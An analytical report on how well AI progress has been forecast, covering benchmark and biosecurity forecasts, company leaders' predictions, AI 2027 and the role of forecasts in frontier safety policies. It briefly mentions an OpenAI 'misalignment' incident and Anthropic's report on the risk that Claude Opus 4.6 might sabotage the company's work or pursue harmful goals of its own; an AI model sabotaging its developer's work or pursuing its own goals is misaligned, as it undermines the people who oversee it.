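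Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts of scores on public tests with the best scores that models later achieved. Forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. They overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. They expected the best score to rise 16 points, from 72% to 88%, but it rose 9 points, to 81%.

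Some forecasters expected rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified because developers compete on it and optimize their models for it. Others pointed out that scores on a test often rise quickly once they start climbing. Both were sensible reasons to expect improvement, but poor guides to how large it would be. A developer could use scores like these to decide how large a safety margin to add to its next forecast.

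### Biological risk

One of the AI abilities that most worry developers is helping someone make a biological weapon. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to forecast important events, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about this. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity. Most had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. In its summary, FRI doesn't name a funder or say that a developer commissioned the study.

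FRI asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how that chance would change if language models reached each of thirteen levels of ability, and if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports these median answers from the experts:

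| Situation | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% in the probability of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 1,200 more expected deaths in that year. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

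The safeguards have two parts. AI companies would make it harder for users to trick their models into giving dangerous answers, and would keep the models' files private so that nobody could remove the protections. Governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. A developer controls only the first part, so it could not achieve the full drop to 0.4% alone. A developer that releases its models for anyone to download would also have to change its business to keep the files private.

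Some of the forecasts can already be scored. The virology test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on it until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. FRI thinks models had probably also reached another of the thirteen levels, on long written questions about biological threats.

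A developer that trusted these dates might have planned to have its safeguards ready by 2030, about five years too late. The conditional forecasts would have been a better guide, because a developer can test each new model and strengthen its safeguards when one passes, without guessing the year.

The outcome by 2028 will reveal little about the accuracy of the epidemic forecasts. If the true risk is 1.5% a year, such an epidemic happens about once in 67 years. After a year without one, a forecaster who said 0.3% would get a very slightly better Brier score than one who said 1.5%, but both would have expected such a year. The forecasts can still show how experts think about the risk and whether their answers are consistent with one another.

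### Comparing the forecasts with a laboratory trial

A later study tested one step in the argument that AI's abilities could lead to an epidemic. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's uses in biology, ran a randomized trial to find out whether language models help novices with laboratory work. In August 2025, before the results were in, it approached FRI about forecasting them. FRI surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

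The trial gave 153 people eight weeks to complete several laboratory tasks with minimal instructions. The most important were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. As Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report, most of the forecasters expected the novices to do better than they did, although the superforecasters came close for the group without AI:

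| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people succeeding in one group and four in the other, which is too few to show that AI made novices worse. The true success rate for people with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1% to 13%, and even 13% is less than half the median forecast.

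The forecasters in the two studies erred in opposite directions. FRI's first group expected AI to take years longer than it did to match experts on a written test, while the second expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. The two results are compatible, since a person who gets excellent advice may still contaminate the cells. The trial also didn't measure how much AI would help a trained scientist. But a developer that uses a written test to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards should expect the test to give an early warning, possibly well before the model helps beginners much in practice.

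Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again after showing them the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some of the agreement may have come from following the group.

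The second group's first answer, a median of 0.3%, matched the first study's baseline, even though o3 had already passed the virology test. The first study's forecasters had expected that result to raise the risk to 1.5%. The new question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Different people answered it, and some may not have known about o3's result. Even so, the comparison is a reason to be careful with the earlier conditional forecast. Experts who imagine a future model passing a test may also imagine it having many other abilities, which a real model that passes may lack.

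In FRI's second survey, the forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did, the median forecast of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of those with AI succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. A developer could use answers like these to commit in advance to stronger safeguards if the results of a new trial passed a certain level.

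The forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 trial, rising to 11% by 2030. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so these forecasts can't be scored yet. They may again be too low for newer models, since 7% is barely above the 2025 result and the models have improved considerably since then.

### Choosing the forecasters

OpenAI's forecasters qualified as experts through their records in forecasting competitions, and the system card doesn't mention any requirement to know about AI or the technology business. With this standard, a developer can't simply choose prominent people who agree with it.

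FRI's laboratory study offers some support for this approach, since superforecasters were closest to the actual results and virologists were furthest away. But the groups were small, and the difference between superforecasters and all the other experts was not statistically significant. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a larger comparison, scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

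A group that mixes forecasters with industry experts therefore seems sensible, especially for a question like OpenAI's. Someone who predicts elections and wars well may not be able to predict how Google will react to a chatbot. Industry experts could explain what a competitor is able to do, and experienced forecasters could help turn that into probabilities. The developer would also have to tell the group enough about its product to make the forecasts useful, which for an unreleased model means sharing secrets.

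Other subjects may need the same mixture. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study of what would happen if AI agents took over AI research. "Acceleration" here means that automated research could compress years of progress into months, and METR notes that people still disagree considerably about this. OpenAI's worry about acceleration was that companies would race one another.

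It is hard to know how often developers ask for such help, because some forecasters who work with AI companies say they can't discuss the details. Some of this confidential work may have influenced decisions. Forecasters disagree about whether to accept these commissions. Some worry that any help to an AI company speeds up dangerous development, while others think it is very important for these companies to have accurate views of how dangerous their systems are. The second argument is stronger when the company is willing to act on an unwelcome answer. A forecaster who is unsure whether it is could ask, before accepting, which decision the forecast will inform and whether the company will publish the numbers.

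## What have AI company leaders predicted, and how accurate were they?

The most widely quoted AI forecasts come from the leaders of AI companies, who make them in interviews, essays and letters to governments, usually without a rule for deciding whether they were right. Several of the predictions whose dates have passed expected progress too soon. OpenAI reports that it met one goal on time, but it set the goal, defined it and judged the result itself. The biggest claims, about AI that can do almost any mental work, are mostly for dates between 2027 and 2030.

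### The predictions

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind (now part of Google) in 2010, has kept to roughly the same date the longest. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) records that he expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he still gives a 50% chance by 2028, but now for an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which could also do things like devise new scientific theories, three to six years later.

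It isn't clear that this is the same forecast. Legg had no exact definition of human-level AI in 2009, and if he meant something like full AGI, he has since moved his date back to the early 2030s. Some of his intermediate predictions were too early. He thought computers that perform 10^18 operations a second would be commonplace by 2020, but no supercomputer officially reached that speed until 2022. In 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by which he meant a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, which could play games, chat and control a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022.

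Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public forecasts, judges this mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to evaluate. *The AI 2027 Report* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) says that by the spring of 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all predicted that AGI would arrive within five years. This secondhand summary doesn't include the leaders' definitions of AGI or their probabilities.

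Amodei has made more specific predictions than most AI company leaders. Several of those below come from *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of a talk that The Singju Post (2025) dates to March 11, 2025. One correct prediction was that Anthropic might that year reach AI Safety Level 3, its category for models that could help an unskilled person make a biological or similar weapon, and it did.

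The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance that one would by the end of 2028.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | Human-level AI around 2025 to 2028 | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
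| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False for the industry; for Anthropic, depends on the count |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Did not happen |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic "may" reach AI Safety Level 3 | End of 2025 | Happened |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields (70–80% confident) | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not yet due |
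| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Coming due |
| Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, by April 2025 | AGI within five years | April 2030 | Not yet due |
| Altman, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that builds its successor without people | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | Not yet due |

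A success rate calculated from this table would be misleading, because leaders make many offhand predictions and people mostly repeat the striking ones. Leaders also choose which of their successes to recall. In the same talk, Amodei said that he and his colleagues had predicted in 2019 that within five years language models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. If they did predict this, it was an excellent forecast, but he was describing it after it had come true.

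### Does AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei thought AI was "three to six months" from writing 90% of the code, which puts the deadline between June and September 2025. He expected programmers to keep deciding what a program was for, planning its overall design and checking whether it was secure, until AI took over those tasks too. He didn't specify whose code he meant.

If Amodei meant everyone's code, he was wrong. Anthropic's study of how people use its programming agent, Claude Code, reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. That share must have been below half in late 2025, when his deadline had already passed. This is rough evidence, since a project without an agent may still contain code copied from a chatbot. Even Google, which builds its own models, has since said that AI's share of its new code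 was 75%.

Amodei's prediction was much closer for his own company. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Code is "merged" when engineers accept it into the company's main body of software. Anthropic's leaders have estimated that Claude writes 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code that may never become part of a product. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because it can't trace all of Claude's work and because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines.

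Claude's share of a company's code depends on which lines are counted. Suppose a company merges 1,000 lines, of which Claude wrote 820, engineers wrote 100 and other software generated 80. Its staff also produce 500 lines of scripts and experiments, of which Claude wrote 480. Claude wrote 82% of the merged lines, but its share rises to 92% if the count includes the scripts and experiments and leaves out the 80 lines generated by other software.

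| What counts as code | Total lines | Lines by Claude | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything merged | 1,000 | 820 | 82% |
| Merged, without the automatically generated lines | 920 | 820 | 89% |
| The same, plus scripts and experiments | 1,420 | 1,300 | 92% |

Amodei would be wrong by the first two ways of counting and right by the third, although all three describe the same work at the company. Even by the third, his prediction had to come true by September 2025, and Anthropic's published figure for merged code is from eight months later.

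AI can also write most of the code without people writing much less than before. Merged code at Anthropic has risen eightfold since 2024. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as they did then, and Claude wrote the rest, Claude's share would be 87.5%. Even an accurate prediction of AI's share of code would therefore not have meant that nine-tenths of programming jobs would disappear.

Amodei seems to have misjudged how quickly people would adopt the technology more than what it could do. He could see his own engineers starting to use Claude Code, but most companies didn't have their head start.

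### OpenAI's research intern

Altman set OpenAI's two dates in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that the fully automated researcher had become the company's "North Star" by March 2026.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built its automated research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI uses "intern" for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reported that the company had acknowledged another incident of "misalignment" the day before, meaning an AI system that didn't behave as its developer intended.

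OpenAI's agents still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone. Tasks that would take a person a few days are several times longer, and OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

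OpenAI also reported heavy use of agents. By mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a research staff member worked, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. eWeek explains that this measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Each researcher also ran more experiments than before, but OpenAI had more computing power to run them on. High-level planning still accounted for very little of what the agents wrote.

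OpenAI has probably met its definition as written, since a human intern needs direction and correction too. But the definition is easy to meet because it doesn't include a success rate or a limit on human help, so a handful of successes on longer tasks would be enough. Heaven's March article described the target as an "autonomous" intern, but OpenAI's September definition doesn't contain that word.

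OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing a date in advance and for publishing an unflattering figure about interventions. It could make its next deadline more informative by deciding now what would count as failure. The automated researcher due in March 2028 is supposed to "work under human supervision" to advance AI and make it safer. OpenAI could claim that systems of very different ability meet that description. Outside judges could give the system a random sample of real research projects, decide in advance how much help it gets, and publish the share it completes.

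### Anthropic's forecast to the White House

Five days before Amodei's talk, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. It defined powerful AI as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use a computer in all the ways a person can. Under this definition, the system can also work on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking questions when necessary, and can control laboratory equipment, robots and factory tools through digital connections.

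Anthropic's wording of the date varied. In the submission, it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", while in a public summary it wrote that "we expect" them to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic also wrote in the submission that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. If powerful AI arrives in the middle of 2028, the prediction in the summary will have been wrong, but the one about the administration will have been right. The prediction worded with "could" would be hard to prove wrong whatever happened.

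By the end of 2026, AI had met parts of the definition. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in the newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof holds up, few prize-winning mathematicians could match the achievement.

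Mathematics is only one discipline, though, and one where a computer can check the answers. The same newsletter calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. A week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's newest model more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways. Anthropic wrote in June that in 2027 AI might manage tasks that take a person weeks, so it evidently didn't think Claude had met that part of the definition yet.

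Anthropic didn't specify how the forecast would be tested or who would judge it, so people will probably disagree about whether it came true. Another forecast in the submission would be much easier to check. Anthropic predicted that by 2027, training a single leading model would require linked computing clusters that draw about five gigawatts of power.

### AI 2027

Some former employees have made more detailed forecasts than the leaders they worked for. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters OpenAI consulted before launching GPT-4, later left the company and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It describes how AI might take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and soon afterwards far exceed human abilities.

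Kokotajlo already had a good record. In 2021 he published a blog post predicting AI's development through 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. The mistakes his post lists include expecting American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in 2022. Kokotajlo also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen.

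A long story with many specific details will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Its timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and not all of them thought 2027 was the most likely year.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from the *AI 2027* scenario. For each measurable prediction, it compared how fast the world had moved with how fast the scenario had. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories, used because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting all 15 equally gives 75%.

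AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, though the forecasters now put the lead at two months or less. Its revenue forecast for OpenAI, $18 billion a year, was slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. In a later exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters who graded the predictions wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

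At 65% of the original pace, AI would automate programming in late 2027 and far exceed people in mid-2029. The forecasters expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts changed several times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI counts as an automated coder once an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to program. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become less confident in extrapolating METR's time horizon, because nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

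They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers by estimating how quickly the gain over working without AI doubles. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. One doubling would make them twice as fast, and another three times as fast. The method still requires measuring the speed-up accurately, which neither Anthropic nor METR has found easy.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the group's scenario, although the same measure had been behind schedule when they graded the scenario earlier. Lifland, Halstead and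 their colleagues now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They published the update quickly and warned that it might contain modeling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%. Because one report can move a forecast this far, developers should plan their safeguards for a wide range of dates rather than the latest median.

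### Expert panels and public forecasts

Larger groups generally expect AGI later than company leaders do. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of the 80% chance that it arrives before 2100.

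In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for its easier question, about "weakly general" AI, and October 2032 for its stricter one. The easier question's median had been November 2027 a year earlier, so the predicted date slipped by nine months even though models improved considerably. One possible reason is that developers gain little by building a single system that passes all four of the question's tests.

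Much of the gap between these dates comes from differing definitions. The Institute's panel forecast when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Legg's minimal AGI only has to do what most people can. A person could reasonably accept 2028 for his version and a date decades later for the panel's.

The panel may also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. An earlier group of its forecasters expected AI to match expert virologists on a written test several years later than it did. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected AI companies to earn about half as much as they actually did, but overestimated the gain on SWE-bench Verified. By contrast, the company leaders whose predictions have come due mostly expected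 too much too soon.

Forecasts about benchmarks can be an early test of longer-range views. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks the tests are a poor guide to useful work. According to Epoch, this is a major reason Lifland's timelines differ from those of Mechanize, an AI company.

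### Do leaders predict rapid progress because it helps them?

AI companies can benefit when people believe progress will be fast. Investors, for example, may pay more for a company whose product might soon do most office work. Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, when it published its June warning that AI might soon improve itself. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that the sale was due on November 19.

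Forecasts can also help a company influence policy. In its White House submission, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, much wider government use of AI, and tighter limits on chip sales to China. These measures would all help an American AI company, and they seem more urgent if powerful AI is two years away. But Anthropic also wrote that developers, including itself, should have to test their systems if evidence showed serious dangers to national security.

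Leaders sometimes make forecasts that seem bad for business. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules when the company announced its research intern. Amodei says Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, partly to avoid starting a race. In a statement defending Anthropic's politics, he also cites its opposition to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. A skeptic could reply that warnings make a product sound powerful, and that large companies can afford rules that would burden smaller rivals. The delay is harder to explain that way, because Anthropic gave up the chance to release the first popular chatbot.

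Self-interest also can't easily explain similar forecasts from people with no AI company to promote. Legg published his before founding an AI company, and Kokotajlo's predictions remained aggressive after he left OpenAI. Both may have wanted attention or influence, but neither needed to raise money for a frontier developer.

The best argument for trusting the leaders' forecasts is that they see models months before the public does. This should help them much more with forecasts a few months ahead than with forecasts about 2030, because the model they are testing privately is often the next one they will sell. Yet Amodei's prediction about code looked only three to six months ahead and concerned the work he could observe best. Knowing what the next model could do wasn't enough to get it right, because he also had to predict how other companies would use it.

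METR's November report is a better test of what insiders know, because its researchers had access to Anthropic but didn't need to attract investors to it. Mowshowitz asks why people needed METR before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own progress. A reasonable answer is that outsiders couldn't tell how much of it was salesmanship. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic's account of faster progress was at least partly right, and that some outsiders were too skeptical of it.

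To separate the effects of better information from those of self-interest, researchers would have to ask leaders and independent forecasters for probabilities on the same questions, on the same day, with clear resolution criteria. Leaders could give any confidential answers to a third party, which would publish them after the relevant model was released. If private knowledge helps, leaders should score better than independent forecasters on questions about the next few months, then lose most of that advantage once everyone can use the model.

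The questions should include some where a high probability doesn't benefit the company, such as whether a competitor will release its next model by a given date. Suppose a leader makes 20 predictions that flatter the company, with an average probability of 80%, and 20 neutral predictions, with an average of 60%. If 12 in each set come true, the leader was 20 percentage points too optimistic about the flattering outcomes and well calibrated on the neutral ones.

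Even that wouldn't prove that the leader was trying to mislead anyone. Google's employees were also too optimistic about their own projects when they bet in a private market, with no investors to impress. The best test would be to compare leaders' public forecasts with the dates they use in their own budgets, computing contracts and safety plans. If a chief executive tells the government to expect powerful AI in 2027 while the company's confidential plans assume 2030, the public forecast is probably a sales pitch. Matching dates wouldn't make the forecast right, but they would show that the leader is acting on it.

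## Where do safety policies and laws require developers to forecast?

A forecast is more likely to affect a decision if a written rule depends on it. Frontier developers' safety policies contain such rules, which commit them to stronger safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. The first policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published in 2023 and 2024, all involved some forecasting. Anthropic has since dropped its explicit requirement and OpenAI has narrowed its own, while Google DeepMind still builds a prediction into its tests. A voluntary European code calls for companies to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk. The frontier AI laws in California and New York don't appear to require anything similar.

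### Why a threshold needs a forecast

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards, such as the ability to help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. Safeguards against theft or misuse can take months to build, so a developer that waited until a model crossed the threshold would have a dangerous model and no safeguards ready for it. Models also improve between tests. The developer therefore needs a warning before a model reaches the threshold, and how early that warning must come depends on how fast the developer expects models to improve.

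If a measured ability doubles every four months and the developer tests for it every six months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. A model that scores just below the developer's threshold for acting today could be 2.8 times as capable at the next test, so the developer has to set that threshold at about a third of the dangerous level. If the danger starts when a model can do tasks that take a person 100 hours, the developer has to act when it can do tasks that take about 35 hours.

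That assumes the developer stops training as soon as the alarm sounds. If it keeps going while it builds the safeguards, it needs a larger margin:

alarm level = dangerous level / 2^((months between tests + months to build safeguards) / doubling time in months)

The table uses three estimates of how quickly METR's time horizon doubles, with tests every six months and safeguards that take six months to build.

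| Doubling time | Alarm level if training stops | Alarm level if training continues |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 55% of the dangerous level | 30% |
| 4 months | 35% | 13% |
| 89 days | 24% | 6% |

The developer chooses how often to test but has to forecast the doubling time. If it kept training on the assumption that the doubling time was seven months, and it was actually 89 days, its model could reach five times the dangerous level before the safeguards were ready. The developer can reduce this risk by testing more often and by building safeguards before anyone is sure they are necessary. The calculation also assumes steady growth, so it offers little protection against an ability that appears suddenly.

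### Anthropic's safety buffer

Anthropic (2023) used similar reasoning in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It measured growth in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as extra computing power. Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would fail the tests while still a factor of six below the level of concern.

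For example, if the level of concern is 600 units of effective compute, the tests should trigger a warning at 100. A model that passes at 99 units is next tested at 396 and fails. Its effective compute can still grow by another 50% before it reaches 600, so Anthropic could keep training while it ran the tests. Anthropic committed to pause if it didn't have the right safeguards by then, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

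Before each training run, Anthropic was to forecast the model's abilities, "including likelihood of the next ASL". An ASL, or AI Safety Level, was a category of risk with its own required safeguards. These forecasts only informed executives and the board, and a bad one could not stop a training run the way a bad test result could.

The sixfold buffer lasted about a year. In an October 2024 review still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It explained that its "current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough guesses. It thought that this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

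Anthropic had also finished its latest tests three days late. Its new policy removed the sixfold figure and allowed six months between tests, because the three-month deadline had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but it also meant that an ability that doubles every four months could grow by a factor of 2.8 between tests, up from 1.7.

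The explanation for dropping the buffer is believable, since developers predict a model's average error much better than its score on a particular test. But uncertainty about the right margin is normally a reason to choose a large one. Anthropic partly made up for the change with a rule that it would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. Under this rule, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, without having established that the model needed them.

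Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required staff to make "informal forecasts about the likelihood that further training and elicitation will improve test results" before the next full round of testing. Elicitation means getting better work out of a model with prompts, tools or a little extra training. In a footnote, Anthropic said it wanted to improve these forecasts until "they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they weren't good enough yet. It also listed "input from expert forecasters" among the things that had helped it decide which dangers to prioritize. Anthropic does not appear to have published a set of these forecasts that outsiders could score.

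| Version of Anthropic's policy | Schedule | Stated buffer | Required forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold | The model's abilities, before each training run |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Full tests after a fourfold increase or six months of other improvements | None | Informal, about results in the next round of tests |
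| 3.4, July 2026 | A public report on risks every three to six months | None | None as a separate step |

### Can the model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at a model that could do everything an entry-level remote researcher at the company does. Anthropic planned to rule this out with an easier test, which checked whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once its models did well on such tests, the results could no longer rule out that a model could do the whole job, so Anthropic asked its staff whether it could.

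Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, describes a survey of 18 employees who used Claude heavily. None thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two described it as close to a complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, based mainly on this survey, according to the model's system card.

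The question about Opus 4.6 asked for a forecast, but a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of the information a forecast can give. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, they could all reasonably have answered no, and Anthropic would have recorded unanimous confidence despite their considerable doubt. If Anthropic had asked for probabilities, it could have seen that doubt and scored the answers three months later.

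Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, all sixteen could have answered no while about one in six of all staff disagreed. They may also have influenced one another, as Google employees who sat close together did when they bet on the company's projects. And they were judging their own employer's product, in a decision that could create more work for the company.

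In this case, a wrong answer would probably have mattered little. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required better security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, which covered much of what the written argument would have. Adopting a safeguard before proving that it is necessary is a good way to deal with an unreliable forecast, at least when the safeguard is a document, though a pause would be harder to adopt this way.

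### Anthropic's third policy

Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the threshold about entry-level researchers. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), AI research counts as automated if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts as automated if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the earlier rate, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

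The word "expect" means that a forecast alone could meet this part of the threshold, but Anthropic does not specify who makes the forecast or how confident they must be. It defines a doubling relative to the fastest sustained progress it had seen, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research. For example, if computing power and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

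METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate is therefore very close to the threshold. The estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic reached the threshold, because METR's range was wide and progress in the fastest earlier period may have been well above the historical average.

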